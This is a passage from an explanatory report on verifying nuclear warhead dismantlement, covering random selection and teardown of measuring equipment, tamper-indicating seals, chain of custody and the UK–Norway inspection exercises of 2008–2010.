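The calculation assumes that the inspectors choose at random, which people do badly. Hauck and colleagues held a workshop at Los Alamos with an organisational psychologist and also drew on research into stage magic. A magician can "force" a card on someone who feels free to take any. A host could steer inspectors in a similar way by putting one copy within easy reach, giving it a longer power cord and reminding everyone that the room closes soon. If the inspectors always took the convenient copy, the host could alter only that one and succeed every time.

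The host could also swap a copy after the inspectors had chosen it. People often miss changes when they are distracted, and they tend to overestimate how much they would notice. Hauck and colleagues mention fire alarms, medical emergencies and birthday cakes as possible distractions.

The proposed remedies start with random selection. Inspectors can use dice or a random number generator, and no one should choose alone. They should pick two copies together, and only then decide which to use and which to tear down. They should occasionally swap the two at the last minute. They should put each copy in a tamper-indicating enclosure as soon as they pick it.

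A flaw that all the copies share would defeat even a perfect selection. The simplest teardown checks whether the unit matches the agreed design. If the flaw is in the design, every unit matches, and the inspector's chance of unknowingly using a flawed copy rises to 100 per cent. Components can cause the same problem. In *Authentication and Certification Approaches for Information Barriers*, a talk to a Norwegian study group, Tolk (2007), of the American laboratory Sandia, recommended "blind buys", buying parts anonymously so that an adversary does not know which ones to doctor. Tolk also advised buying enough processors and memory chips for the whole inspection regime, from a single production lot where practical. The chips should then all look alike, which makes inspection easier, but any defect in that lot would be in every machine.

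The teardown may also miss an alteration. If the laboratory has an independent 50 per cent chance of recognising each altered copy it takes apart, the host does best to alter five of the ten, and its chance of success rises to 22.6 per cent. If the laboratory cannot recognise the alteration at all, the host can alter every copy and is certain to succeed.

Modern electronics make that last case possible. Kowitt, Moore and colleagues (2026) argue in *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier* that nobody can currently confirm that a digital chip, with its millions of tiny transistors, has no hidden circuits. Their information barrier uses no digital chips. It consists of about 500 separate resistors, transistors and similar parts, mostly of very common types, which an inspector can X-ray, test or cut open one by one. Only 15 of them receive raw detector signals,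 which might contain secrets. The circuit counts neutrons that arrive within agreed intervals after a pulse, and lights display the count. At the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, it distinguished highly enriched uranium from depleted uranium, which stood in for a fake.

That is probably the most promising way to make a teardown conclusive, at least for a measurement simple enough to do without a computer. But Kowitt and colleagues did not work out how to authenticate the detector, the power supply or the neutron generator, or how to establish where the parts came from. Someone could still substitute a doctored component at the factory or in transit.

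Finally, custody may lapse after the selection. A host that can open the chosen copy overnight without leaving a trace does not have to risk an altered copy being picked for teardown. It can present ten clean copies, let the inspector tear down three and then alter the chosen one. A host that had altered every copy beforehand could instead swap the teardown copies for clean ones on the way to the border. MacArthur, Hauck and colleagues write in their 2010 paper that random selection changes the authentication problem without solving it, making time and access easier but continuity of knowledge harder.

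Vavrek and colleagues assume that a host can defeat most seals, locks and passwords undetected, so they test the device again after the host has had it. Before handing it over, the inspector runs it through a secret series of random settings, such as detector voltage, gain and measuring time, and records the gamma-ray spectrum each time. After getting it back, the inspector repeats the series and compares the spectra.

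Two spectra measured without tampering never match exactly, because radioactive decay is random. For each energy channel, the test squares the difference between the two counts and divides it by their sum, then averages the results over all channels. Chance alone would produce an average near 1, and a much larger one suggests tampering. In one trial attack, hidden code duplicated a random 10 per cent of the gamma-ray detections during inspection hours, so that a weapon with a tenth of its material missing would look complete. The code was in a general-purpose software library, so checking the measurement program would not have exposed it. The method detected both kinds of tampering that Vavrek and colleagues tried.

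For warheads, the inspector would have to run the second test before the measurement, because the host would keep the device afterwards. The comparison also needs full spectra, which an information barrier hides, so the parties would need an open mode like the AVNG's. The inspector would then again have to ask whether the machine behaves the same way once the screen is gone.

The functional tests in step 5 have similar limits. MacArthur, Hauck and Thron think it is possible, though not simple, to prepare plutonium standards that the host owns and the inspector trusts. They find it hard to see how anyone could put a standard into the machine without the host knowing which one it was, so the host could leave a hidden switch off during the test. When they wrote, they knew of no comprehensive study of which tests a host might allow.

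A more basic weakness of the proposal is that it assumes both governments are committed to the agreement. The paper offers reciprocity as a restraint, since each side will host some inspections and conduct others. That would have some effect between the United States and Russia, but none where the inspecting country has no warheads of its own to show.

### The UK–Norway information barrier

In 2007, Britain and Norway began developing an information barrier to find out how two parties could come to trust the same device. It is the best documented attempt at joint design by a nuclear-weapon state and a state without nuclear weapons. The two countries considered joint design essential because the barrier's only output was a coloured light.

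The partners built two prototypes from one design. Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment built one, and two Norwegian institutes built the other. Each had a germanium detector and a battery-powered electronic unit made of standard commercial parts, laid out so that an inspector could check for unauthorised changes. The first software recognised cobalt-60, which stood in for plutonium so that the partners could discuss the design without a proliferation risk. Both prototypes went through an agreed series of tests before the teams used them in the June 2009 exercise.

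Swapping modules before a measurement was a small-scale form of random selection. Examining the removed module gives direct evidence about that module only. It also supports confidence in the replacement if the inspector picks the replacement at random from the same stock, but much less so if the host chooses it out of the inspector's sight.

After a measurement, the inspector could still examine every module except the one that processed the data. That module had to stay closed because it had handled the secret spectrum, but it is also where a dishonest host would most want to hide a switch. The inspector would therefore have to resolve any doubts about it before the measurement, or by taking apart a duplicate. The partners had only two prototypes, so there was no batch to choose a duplicate from, and in 2009 they carried out these checks only notionally.

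They continued to develop the barrier after the exercise. By 2015 it could confirm that plutonium was present and show whether the ratio of plutonium-239 to plutonium-240 was above an agreed threshold. According to Norway and the United Kingdom, the team tested it on real plutonium in the autumn of 2012 at Dounreay, a nuclear site in Scotland, with inspectors from Euratom, the European nuclear agency, present. The samples weighed hundreds of grams each and covered a range of ratios. The team then modified the barrier to make it more accurate, and in 2014 tested the new analysis against internationally recognised plutonium standards.

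The partners also wrote two versions of the software, one in Ada and one in assembly language, to learn which would be easier to authenticate. Both performed the same mathematics. Assembly language is much closer to what the processor executes. Ada, a high-level language, is easier for an inspector to read, but the inspector then also has to trust the compiler that translates it into machine code.

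In 2015 the two governments still called the barrier a research tool and said several factors would make it difficult to use in a real inspection. They described authenticating equipment to both parties' satisfaction, and then keeping custody of it, as "elaborate and time-consuming processes".

Norwegian researchers later found weaknesses in the information barrier's method. *Investigating the method of UK-Norway initiative Information Barrier* (Reistad, Syed and colleagues, 2019) applied the published algorithm to plutonium data collected during the barrier's development. The preliminary results showed a few discrepancies in how the algorithm fitted peaks in the gamma-ray spectrum, and the paper concluded that the designers had paid too little attention to background radiation. It also examined whether other radioactive sources could spoil the result. *Testing And Verifying Information Barrier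 Methodology On Spent Fuel Assemblies* (Syed, Hustveit and colleagues, 2021) then tried the algorithm on data from used reactor fuel. The results agreed well with those of an established analysis program, with some discrepancies caused partly by other radioactive substances in the fuel.

The researchers, some of whom worked for institutions that had taken part in the Initiative, found these weaknesses by running the algorithm on real data. Every faithful copy of the barrier would have them, so a teardown would only have confirmed that the copies matched the design. Nobody has suggested that anyone introduced the weaknesses deliberately.

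## How a tag or seal convinces both sides

Random selection protects a measuring machine only while someone watches the chosen copy. Nobody can watch it day and night for weeks, so both parties have to rely on seals for the machine as well as the containers it measures.

### What an intact seal shows

An inspector who finds the seal on a cabinet undamaged in the morning can conclude that nobody opened the cabinet overnight in any way the seal would reveal. Even this conclusion depends on three conditions:

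- The seal closes the right thing. A sound seal on the door means little if the back panel comes off, or if the detector was never in the cabinet.
- Nobody can copy the seal. Otherwise the host could cut it, open the cabinet and fit a duplicate.
- The inspector gets an honest reading. If the check relies on a photograph or an electronic reader, someone could have tampered with the camera or the reader instead.

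The IAEA's *Safeguards Techniques and Equipment* (2011), a handbook of the agency's inspection methods, divides a sealing system into the enclosure, the wire or other means of attachment, and the seal itself. Inspectors have to examine all three. For some containers the IAEA also uses a laser to map the cracks, pits and dents in the surface, because the map would change if someone cut the container open and welded it shut.

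A seal has to record access permanently and unambiguously, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's web collection *Chain of Custody, Tags, Seals & Tamper-Indicating Enclosures*. Ambiguity hurts the host as well as the inspector, because a seal torn by accident can look just like one torn on purpose, and an honest host may have no way to prove its innocence.

### The glitter seal

In the 2009 exercise, both sides contributed to each seal. From the account that Norway and the United Kingdom gave, the procedure went roughly like this:

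1. The host supplied a commercial adhesive seal, so its safety and security staff knew what was entering the building.
2. Shortly before use, the inspectors added glitter in adhesive to the seal. They did this at the inspector station, an office in the low-security part of the site.
3. Host staff applied the seal in the secure area while the inspectors watched.
4. The teams photographed the glitter pattern, and the host released the picture to the inspector station.
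5. At the next check they took another photograph. The inspectors then used their own software to switch rapidly between the two pictures and look for differences.

The glitter had to come from the inspectors because the host, which supplied the seals, could have kept duplicates with the same serial numbers. Anderson and colleagues write that a skilful counterfeiter could probably copy any commercial tag, which is why Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment turned to random patterns. If the host had also supplied the glitter pattern, it could have tried to prepare matching pairs before the inspectors arrived. Because the pattern formed only when the inspectors scattered the glitter, nobody could prepare a match in advance, and even the inspectors could not have reproduced it.

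The glitter identifies the seal but does not show that the seal was sound when it arrived. An opponent who can get at a security product before it is installed can usually defeat it, according to the textbook chapter *Security Printing and Seals*. Here the host had the seals first, and the method relied on the commercial seal itself to show damage. Inspectors could reduce the risk by picking seals at random from the host's stock and testing some to destruction, much as they would tear down copies of a detector.

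The camera is another weak point. The inspectors used their own software, so the host could not rig the comparison. But the host supplied the equipment for the secure area, and a rigged camera could have produced an old picture of an unbroken seal. The inspectors could see by eye whether the seal was torn, but they could not check its glitter pattern from memory. The camera therefore needs authentication and custody as much as the detector does.

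### Comparing the pictures

The rapid switching is called blink or flicker comparison. A screen alternates the two photographs in the same position, so anything unchanged stays still and anything different seems to flash. Norway and the United Kingdom found it very effective, but opinions differed on how far to rely on human judgement, and the two countries suggested looking into automation.

The Atomic Weapons Establishment had found that people compared random patterns better than computers did, partly because changing light levels in the facility made the software less reliable. To control the lighting, Weeks, Phillips and colleagues built a reader that holds a camera in a fixed position in front of the seal and lights the seal from four corners in turn (*Analog Video Authentication and Seal Verification Equipment Development*, 2012). The tags contained reflective particles in epoxy, a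 more refined version of the glitter. The particles reflect light differently from each angle, so a forger would have to match several pictures at once.

The reader also saved time. In earlier exercises people had held the camera by hand, so software had to align each picture with the original, which could take minutes. A dismantlement exercise in November 2011 used more than 100 tags and seals, with several pictures of each. At two minutes a picture and four pictures a seal, aligning one round of pictures for 100 seals would take over 13 hours. Weeks and colleagues thought that comparing every picture would have been impossible, and that leaving some unchecked would have seriously weakened the chain of custody. With the reader, the pictures could be compared without further preparation, and host staff could take them without training.

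Some sources of false alarms remained. The teams took the first picture of one type of small plastic seal before assembling it, so the seal looked more translucent than in later pictures. Inspectors who did not know this might have suspected that someone had swapped the seal.

The IAEA's traditional metal seal would be awkward to use on warheads, because inspectors detach it and take it to Vienna for checking, and a host might refuse to let an object that had been near a warhead leave the country. The seal's identifying marks are random scratches and smears of solder inside a metal cap, which staff in Vienna compare with pictures taken when it was installed. In 2011 the agency was checking about 20,000 of these seals a year. An interviewee in Nuclear Engineering International calls the search for signs of tampering "relatively subjective". The IAEA has since introduced a seal with etched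 patterns that inspectors can check on site with a custom reader, which would suit a warhead facility better.

### What went wrong with the seals in 2009

The inspectors put seals on the containers and inside the dismantlement rooms. Over time, some of the seals began to peel off the painted walls. Better seals alone might not have helped, because the paint was partly to blame and the host had to agree to the surfaces the seals would touch. It was also hard to photograph the glitter clearly in awkward corners.

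Applying and checking so many seals took a great deal of time, and the inspectors found the vehicles almost impossible to seal to their satisfaction. Covered tools left another gap. Nobody could seal them because the host needed them for the dismantlement, but a cover could also have hidden a shielded container.

More seals also mean more false alarms. If each of 100 seals independently had a 1 per cent chance of working loose overnight, the inspectors would find at least one loose seal on 63 per cent of mornings. They would have to investigate so often that they might start to excuse loose seals, which would help a dishonest host.

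Norway and the United Kingdom concluded that the seals might be adequate for a short time but that longer periods would need new ideas, because the host could use a state's resources to find and exploit any weakness. The IAEA is stricter and intends adhesive seals only for temporary uses of 24 hours or less. The notional dismantlement in 2009 lasted several days, and storage under a real treaty could last years.

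### The fibre-optic seal

A torn adhesive seal does not show when it tore. For longer periods, the IAEA uses an electronic optical sealing system (EOSS), which also records times. A loop of optical fibre, which can be more than a kilometre long, runs through the closure and back to a small box. The box sends a pulse of laser light around the loop about eight times a second. If someone opens the loop, the box records the date, the time and how long it stayed open. The seal is reusable, so it suits places that staff have to enter regularly.

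These records help inspectors tell a routine opening from an attempt to cheat. If the log shows the loop was open for 40 seconds at 10:15 on Tuesday, they can check the camera footage from that minute.

The box also has switches that detect if someone opens the housing and a lining of fine wires that detects drilling. In either case, the box erases the secret keys it uses to authenticate and encrypt its messages, so the seal could no longer send a valid message even if an intruder repaired the housing perfectly. A back-up battery that lasts about ten years keeps enough power available to erase the keys.

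In 2011 the IAEA knew of no way to splice the fibre between pulses, though that does not prove it can't be done. Gov1's *New nuclear seal of approval emerging* reports that Oak Ridge National Laboratory developed a "quantum seal" to deal with a known vulnerability in some types of optical seal, but it does not name EOSS as one of them.

The IAEA allows a state's own staff to attach an EOSS seal, provided that inspectors verify it before anyone detaches it. This could save inspectors many journeys. *Developing reliable safeguards seals for application verification and removal by State operators* (Finch, Smartt and Haddal, 2017) considers Sweden's repository for spent nuclear fuel, where staff would seal and unseal transport casks almost daily for decades. But the seal's log begins when the loop closes, so it cannot show what was in the cask at that moment. For a warhead part, an inspector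 would still need to be present at the sealing or have other evidence of the contents.

The inspector needs a dedicated electronic reader to read the log, and so has to trust the reader as well as the seal. If the host supplies the reader, the inspector has to authenticate it and then keep it in custody, perhaps under a simpler seal. This problem arose in a 2022 exercise, when the reader developed a fault and nobody declared the replacement authenticated, according to the German Federal Foreign Office and French Ministry of Europe and Foreign Affairs' *Documentation of the NuDiVe 2022 exercise*.

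Inspectors could trust the reader less if they could take the seal's authenticated record away and check it on their own computer. A rigged reader could then withhold the record but could not forge it. However, the host might not let the record leave the building. Norway and the United Kingdom expected a host to approve handwritten notes and photographs of seals, but probably not complex data files or electronic equipment. An encrypted file would be especially hard to approve because the host could not see what was in it, so a record that was authenticated but not encrypted would have a better chance.

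Hosts may object to the seal itself. Anderson and colleagues report that the Atomic Weapons Establishment considered most of the IAEA's recent work on seals and tags too complex for dismantlement. Simpler designs may help. *Non-RF Chain of Custody Item Monitor (CoCIM) Development Report* describes a version of an American electronic seal without its usual radio, so the host has one less transmitter to worry about.

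Certification can also make electronic devices harder to use. In the 2011 exercise, the inspectors had a sealed clock that displayed authentication codes to a surveillance camera. Connecting a computer to the clock would have voided the host's certification, so someone had to type the clock's secret key into a database by hand. Weeks and colleagues note that this risked typing errors and made the key less secure.

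### One shared seal or two national seals

To seal a spare detector jointly, the parties can agree on one shared seal, which each of them photographs and checks, or each can put its own seal on the same closure.

| | One shared seal | Two national seals |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed opening | Both parties attend, check the seal and break it | Both attend, and each checks and removes its own seal |
| Who can block an agreed opening | Either party, by staying away | Either party, by staying away |
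| What each party has to trust | The shared seal and the way they read it | Its own seal, and that the other's hides nothing harmful |
| One seal fails by accident | Both lose continuity of knowledge | Only the owner of the failed seal loses it |

Neither arrangement physically stops the host, which controls the building and can break any seal if it accepts the consequences.

The power to block an agreed opening can cause trouble even between honest parties. Tolk and Zendel (2009), in *Considerations for Joint Use of Equipment*, discuss instruments that the IAEA shares with states or the operators of civil nuclear plants. These are kept under IAEA seals or common seals, and the other party cannot reach them unless the IAEA is present, which becomes a problem when something breaks down. In a warhead plant, a failed power supply could hold up work until an inspector arrived. An agreement would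 therefore need a deadline for inspectors to attend and a rule for emergencies such as fires. In an emergency, the host could break the seals at once, and the parties would treat whatever was behind them as unverified.

When the host and the inspector each apply one national seal, neither seal is a back-up for the other. If the inspector's seal falls off and the host's stays intact, the inspector learns nothing from the host's seal, because the host could have removed it and put on another. Each party would need two seals of its own to have a back-up. Using two seals instead of one also makes an accidental failure more likely. If each seal has an independent 1 per cent chance of failing, at least one of the two will fail about 2 per cent of the time.

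What to do after a failure depends on what was under the seal. The parties can take a spare detector out of service, and the inspector can tear it down if it has never handled secret data. They can do neither with a pit, so they would have to measure it again through the information barrier and accept a gap in the record.

Both parties may also learn at once that a shared electronic seal has stopped working. Tolk and Zendel warn that a party with access to the data could exploit a failure, and they consider this especially problematic with seals. If the inspector has its own encrypted seal, the host may not know that the seal has failed.

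If both parties hold the same secret key for a shared electronic seal, either could forge the seal's messages. Public-key cryptography avoids this because the device signs its messages with a private key that stays inside it, and anyone can check them with the matching public key. The IAEA says this helps make its newer surveillance cameras easy to use jointly with states. But the parties would still have to trust whoever created the private key, and the Los Alamos proposal for jointly designed equipment rules out secret keys altogether.

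Two national seals are probably the better choice for warhead work, because neither party has to rely on a seal that the other might know how to defeat. The main drawback is that the host has to certify the inspector's seal. The glitter seal is a simple way to make that easier, since the inspector adds only something passive that the host can examine. No published trial seems to compare the two arrangements directly.

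### How often to check, and what else to use

Published tests have found that many seals can be defeated. *Anti-Evidence Seals*, in which Johnston and Warner describe their own alternative designs, refers to "fundamental vulnerabilities" in conventional seals. Smartt's *Puck and Puck/SAW Loop Seals (Final Report)* (2025) says that seals have to keep improving because adversaries do. The IAEA has an independent body assess every sealing system it authorises, but a good assessment can become outdated.

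Tolk and Zendel assume an opponent that knows everything about the system except the passwords and secret keys, can probably get a copy to practise on, and can make exact counterfeits of any enclosure it damages. They add that without adequate protection, the IAEA's only valid answer when asked whether anyone had ever tampered with its equipment would be "I don't know".

Checking seals more often gives the host less time to work on the seal in place, but does not limit how long it can practise on copies elsewhere. A daily check is not much better than a weekly one if the host has already learned to open a seal in ten minutes. Unannounced checks would help more, since the host could not be sure of having even ten minutes. The inspectors also need enough time to do the checks. If the seals in one building take a day to photograph and compare, an inspection team cannot check them all every day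 and still get other work done.

Inspectors therefore need layers of protection that work in different ways. Norway and the United Kingdom recommend planning seals, cameras and radiation monitoring as a single strategy. Fifty seals of one type may offer little more protection than one against a host that has learned to defeat that type. A camera adds more because the host has to defeat it separately. If a seal and a camera each missed one intrusion in five, and their failures were independent, only one in 25 would get past both. The advantage shrinks if one power cut disables both, or if a single rigged computer handles the pictures from both.

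The 2009 inspectors felt that they had rushed to finish the work instead of stepping back to consider the area. They wanted to assess how a host might cheat, and how likely each method was, before choosing their measures. Such an assessment could also reduce the number of seals. For example, the teams agreed that notional cameras could watch exits the host had promised not to use, because the view would reveal nothing sensitive. One camera on a doorway could spare the inspectors some of the work of sealing and checking everything behind it.

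## Following a mock warhead through a facility: the UK–Norway exercises

Seals, cameras and radiation monitors protect a warhead part only if inspectors install them in the right order and leave no gaps between them. In 2008 and 2009, Britain and Norway tested a complete sequence on a mock bomb, from its arrival at a dismantlement plant to the storage of its pit. VERTIC, a London organisation that researches verification, attended as an independent observer. Its report, by Cliff and colleagues, describes several mishaps that the two governments' paper does not mention.

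### The invented treaty and the first visit

In the exercises' scenario, Torland (played by Norway) had ten Odin bombs left and invited Luvania (played by Britain) to verify the dismantlement of one. The work would count as complete once the pit was in a monitored store. Norway and the United Kingdom say they swapped their real roles to let each side see the problem from the other's position and to reduce the risk of spreading weapon secrets. To reduce that risk further, the planners held both exercises in Norway, built the mock bomb around a cobalt-60 source, and designed the plant from generic elements that any weapons complex might contain.

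An important British aim was to show states without nuclear weapons how complicated dismantlement is. Cliff and colleagues write that Britain regarded workable inspection procedures as a bonus.

The British inspectors first came in December 2008 for a familiarization visit, when they toured the buildings and negotiated a monitoring plan. The two teams had to settle which rooms the inspectors could seal, who would apply the seals and who would break them, and where to take measurements. They also had to plan for emergencies, such as a fire alarm that forced the host to rush a warhead part into storage. The inspectors wanted two lines of defence at every point, so that if one failed they could use the other to find out what had happened.

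Torland refused outright to let Luvania use the information barrier on the bomb before it went into a container. Luvania had asked because, once the container was closed, the barrier might be measuring some other object inside it. Torland suspected a ploy, and the inspectors admitted that they had partly wanted a longer look at the bomb's shape and casing. The British participants thought a real host would probably refuse as well. A few inspectors did see the outer casing before dismantlement began.

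The written plan lacked detail in several areas. There was no time for another round of negotiations, so the organisers asked the British players what was missing and supplied the answers as the minutes of an imaginary workshop. Many of the British players later admitted they had not read the minutes.

### From the empty room to the monitored store

The monitoring visit followed in June 2009 and lasted several days. The custody sequence went roughly as follows:

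1. The inspection team swept the empty dismantlement area with hand-held gamma-ray and neutron monitors, to make sure that no radioactive material was already there.
2. Immediately afterwards, the teams put seals on the inside of the rooms. The inspectors took control of the remaining entrances, which the parties had reduced to the minimum that the work required.
3. The bomb arrived in a closed container. The information barrier checked that the radiation from it matched Torland's declaration.
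4. Host staff dismantled the bomb out of the inspectors' sight. Radiation monitors checked every person, tool and container going in or out, except for sealed containers that Torland declared to hold the bomb or its components.
5. After each stage, the host presented the pit in a different container, and the barrier checked it. Ordinary radiation monitors checked all the other containers, which could leave only if they showed no radioactive material.
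6. The teams sealed the pit's container. At the end of each day it went into an interim store, which they secured for the night.
7. When the dismantlement was complete, the inspection team swept the area again to make sure that nothing had stayed behind.
8. The pit travelled to a separate monitored store.

Steps 4 to 6 covered removing the physics package from the casing and then separating the pit from the explosive.

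The sweeps and the checks on people and empty containers are absence measurements, which use radiation monitors to confirm that a place, person or object holds no nuclear material. They need no information barrier, because a container with no nuclear material has no nuclear secrets to protect. The inspectors could therefore read the monitors directly, whereas with the barrier they saw only a light.

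### How the checks covered one another's gaps

If Torland had wanted to keep the pit and send a substitute to the store, it would have needed a second radioactive source to turn the barrier's light green. The first sweep should have found a source hidden in the room beforehand, and the monitor at the entrance should have detected one that a worker carried in later.

Torland would also have had to get the real pit out. If it had put the pit in a container labelled as holding explosive, the container would have failed its absence measurement. If it had left the pit in the room, the second sweep should have found it. Taking the pit out through an unused door would have required breaking a seal and passing a camera.

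The barrier's green light showed that a container held enough cobalt-60, but not that it was the same cobalt-60 that had gone in. The inspectors could conclude that it was the same only because absence measurements gave them reason to believe there was no other source in the building.

A sweep shows only that a room is empty at the moment someone checks it. With seals on the doors, the inspectors did not have to repeat the sweep the next morning, which saved a lot of time because sweeping was very slow.

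Cameras could help to explain a disturbed seal. During the visit, the inspectors found that someone had tampered with some of the seals. The cameras in the exercise were only notional, so the players had to imagine the footage. According to Cliff and colleagues, it showed that an employee who had not been told about the exercise had pulled on a door. The incident shows why inspectors want cameras as a backup to seals, but it doesn't show that a real camera would have recorded the employee clearly enough to explain the tampering.

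Cameras could not replace the seals, because the host allowed them only where the view was harmless.

Using both gamma and neutron monitors made it harder to hide plutonium behind shielding. Lead stops gamma rays well but lets most neutrons through, while plastic slows and absorbs neutrons but stops few gamma rays. A host would need thick layers of both, which would make the container large and heavy. The exercise could not test this properly because the mock pit used cobalt-60, which emits no neutrons for the neutron monitor to detect. Cobalt-60's gamma rays also penetrate shielding much better than most of plutonium's do, so a sweep that easily detects cobalt might miss plutonium behind the same shield.

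The building also affects how well the checks work. Norway and the United Kingdom prefer buildings that inspectors can walk around, because heavy earth banks against the walls could hide a cavity. They also say that floor plans are unlikely to show enough three-dimensional detail for planning the custody measures.

### Controlling people, notes and data

Torland asked for a short CV from each inspector in advance, for a notional background check. Its guards checked the inspectors' identities every time they entered the high-security area from the low-security one. To show that they had given up their phones and watches, the inspectors notionally changed into clothing the host provided and went through a metal detector search. If a single inspector failed to give up a forbidden item, Torland could cancel the whole visit. Inside, escorts accompanied the inspectors, covers hid sensitive objects,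 and markings showed where they could not go.

The host checked the inspectors' note pads and also controlled the release of their measurements. Both parties held the data jointly until Torland officially released them to the inspector station, where the inspectors could use their own computers. Joint holding was presumably meant to stop the host from altering the data before release and the inspectors from taking them away early.

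Facts that are harmless on their own, such as a container's size, its weight and the time needed to unload it, can reveal a secret when combined, so checking each one separately is not enough to protect the host. Norway and the United Kingdom suggest that a host might agree to requests only "in principle" until it has seen all of them.

In practice, Torland lost control of the inspectors. It did not have enough staff to both guard them and help them with their work, and some of its facility staff were unsure which job was theirs. At times the inspectors outnumbered their hosts, and some inspectors could have taken measurements without supervision.

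Cliff and colleagues report a more serious lapse. The monitoring plan required host staff to take every measurement under the inspectors' supervision, but because of misunderstandings the inspectors took them all themselves. The unread minutes may have been one reason. This would have alarmed a real host, since an inspector operating a detector could have pointed it at something secret. It also makes the inspectors' confidence in the results harder to interpret, because real inspectors who could only watch the measurements might have been less sure of them.

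One remedy would be to make some escorts responsible for security and others for the technical work, so that each had fewer rules to learn. However, that might require more people, and some facilities limit how many can be inside at once.

### How much the 2009 exercise proved

The barrier confirmed the notional plutonium all four times it was used. The inspectors reported "a high degree of confidence" that the objects Torland had declared as the Odin weapon had moved through the declared process. Torland was satisfied that it had given away no secrets. Norway and the United Kingdom concluded that it should be possible to keep custody of a warhead throughout dismantlement once the technology is good enough.

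The 2009 exercise is good evidence that the sequence is workable, since two teams with conflicting priorities carried it out on a tight timetable and the inspectors never lost track of the pit. Because the host never tried to cheat, the exercise is much weaker evidence that the sequence would detect cheating. Unlike Field Test 34, it therefore produced no detection rate, only the two teams' opinions.

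The participants identified several points at which Torland could have diverted material or faked a measurement. Norway and the United Kingdom respond that a host could not have predicted these opportunities and that they were unlikely to recur, and ask whether a host would have risked using them. This is a reasonable reply for the opportunities that arose from confusion on the day, but it is less convincing for the covered tools, because the host decides beforehand what to cover and could plan a diversion around it.

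The biggest gap was that authentication and custody of the equipment were only notional. This matters even more for the absence measurements than for the barrier, because a monitor rigged to read low gives the same result as an empty room. The host supplied the monitors, so one altered design could have defeated the first sweep, the checks at the entrance, the checks on outgoing containers and the final sweep. Testing each monitor with a small radioactive source before use, as inspectors did under START, would expose one that had stopped working but might not expose one with a hidden switch.

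Cliff and colleagues identify the connection between the detector and the information barrier as another weakness, because somebody could copy or change the full radiation signal before it reaches the barrier. They are more cautious than the inspectors about the overall result. They think the team could have only "some confidence" that the warhead had been dismantled, and that the host's openness contributed to the inspectors' stronger finding. Several inspectors also complained that custody began "too late", at the plant entrance, for them to know that the object was the declared warhead.

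### A host that put security first

The Norwegian site was not a high-security facility, so the teams had only lightly simulated the security measures. Britain hosted a third exercise in December 2010 at a site belonging to its Atomic Weapons Establishment. The building was in a low-security area and had no connection to dismantlement, but the staff fitted it with the kinds of controls a weapons complex would have.

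The UK-Norway Initiative's *The United Kingdom*, the official report on this exercise, describes how the planners made it more confrontational. They told the British hosts to put security first, to act as if they had little inspection experience, and to react to requests instead of offering help. The Norwegian inspectors included people who had inspected chemical weapons sites or civil nuclear plants. They were to make a familiarization visit to the building where an Odin bomb would first arrive. They had one day to negotiate and one day on site, followed by a day of review.

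| What the inspectors wanted | What the host allowed |
|---|---|
| Maps and building plans | None, because the layout was part of the site's security |
| A satellite-navigation reading to confirm the location | None; even host staff could not take one |
| Details of how warheads moved between buildings | None, and no observation of the transport |
| The construction of the warhead container | None, because the container was also part of the security plan |
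| Background radiation readings | Postponed, because they might reveal what went on in the building |
| A trial of seals on the container | Host seals, which the inspectors chose at random and the host applied |
| Entry to the building | Two visits of up to 75 minutes, with four inspectors each |

The host cited explosives and radiation safety rules as the reason for limiting visit length and group size. It also had an unspoken security motive, since small groups on short visits are easier to control. An inspector would struggle to tell the two reasons apart. Cliff and colleagues had noted after the earlier exercises that a cynical host might use safety rules to restrict access, and here even a host that intended to comply found them useful for this.

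A misunderstanding about the term "the facility" made the visits even shorter. The inspectors took it to mean the room with the container in it, but the host meant the whole building, including the area where everyone changed into protective clothing. Changing clothes therefore used up a significant part of the 75 minutes.

Inside, the inspectors had to stay on marked walkways. They could not approach the walls or look into neighbouring areas, so they could not identify possible routes for diverting material. They could not tell how well seals would protect the container because they did not know how it was built. They also could not rule out that the host might fake a radiation measurement in a room they had barely seen.

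### Losing sight of a bag of seals

The seal trial tested equipment custody on a small scale. The host presented seals of an agreed type that had not yet been in the high-security area. The inspectors picked two sets at random and took one off the site to examine destructively. The host carried the other set in a clear plastic bag, which the inspectors kept in view at all times. In the storage building, host staff put the seals on the container and photographed them, and one inspector then approached to check that they were secure.

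The random selection worked, but custody failed because both sides lost sight of the seals at some points between their selection and use. Someone could have swapped the bag during those gaps, and the inspectors could then have learned nothing about the seals on the container from those in the laboratory. The UK-Norway Initiative's *The United Kingdom* (2012), a set of slides about the exercise, calls the management of equipment and data movement "unsatisfactory".

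This is probably the most useful result of the three exercises for anyone who plans to place measuring devices in another party's building. Two cooperative governments tried to watch one bag for part of one day and failed, even though both knew this was the point of the trial. A detector would be bulkier and harder to swap, but the parties would have to protect it for much longer, through identity checks, searches and changes of clothing that repeatedly separate people from what they carry. Closing the bag with a joint seal straight after the selection would have been safer, because a moment's inattention would not have mattered.

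Norway and the United Kingdom concluded in 2015 that managed access has to cover people and also equipment while it is being set up, used and retrieved. They also suggested that a host could relax some of the secrecy around a building by telling inspectors more about it in confidence, then changing its security arrangements to compensate. The same approach would not work for a warhead design, because the host cannot change the design after revealing it.

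The inspectors met their formal objectives in 2010 but had little confidence in what they had learned. The official report attributes much of the greater confidence in the earlier exercises to a cooperative host. That is plausible, but the comparison is rough because the 2010 inspectors were different people, had only two days, saw one building and never followed a warhead through the plant. Their confidence might have been low even with a helpful host.

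### Trust mistaken for confidence

In December 2011, Britain and Norway discussed their findings in London with representatives of 12 states without nuclear weapons and with American experts. According to *The UK*, the UK-Norway Initiative's report on the workshop, delegates noted that real inspections might be more hostile than the exercises. They also discussed how much confidence would be enough, since complete certainty is impossible. The two governments had no agreed definition of confidence and no way to measure it.

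King's College London studied the problem with funding from both governments. Its researchers defined confidence as what a person knows to be true from evidence, and trust as what a person believes to be true because of positive expectations about someone else's motives. A government may trust another without having any means of detecting a breach, or distrust it while being sure of catching one.

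The researchers studied this in student exercises that began in 2013 at a working nuclear site in Norway. Six had taken place by April 2015, with participants from Egypt, Germany, Russia, South Africa, Britain and the United States. Reistad counted eight in a later talk, *Disarmament Verification*. The students attended lectures and received a briefing on the treaty, the access rules and their own rights. They then played inspectors or hosts at a single dismantlement plant where the chain of custody had already been broken. The two sides discussed what might have caused the break and negotiated over whether the inspectors could accept it.

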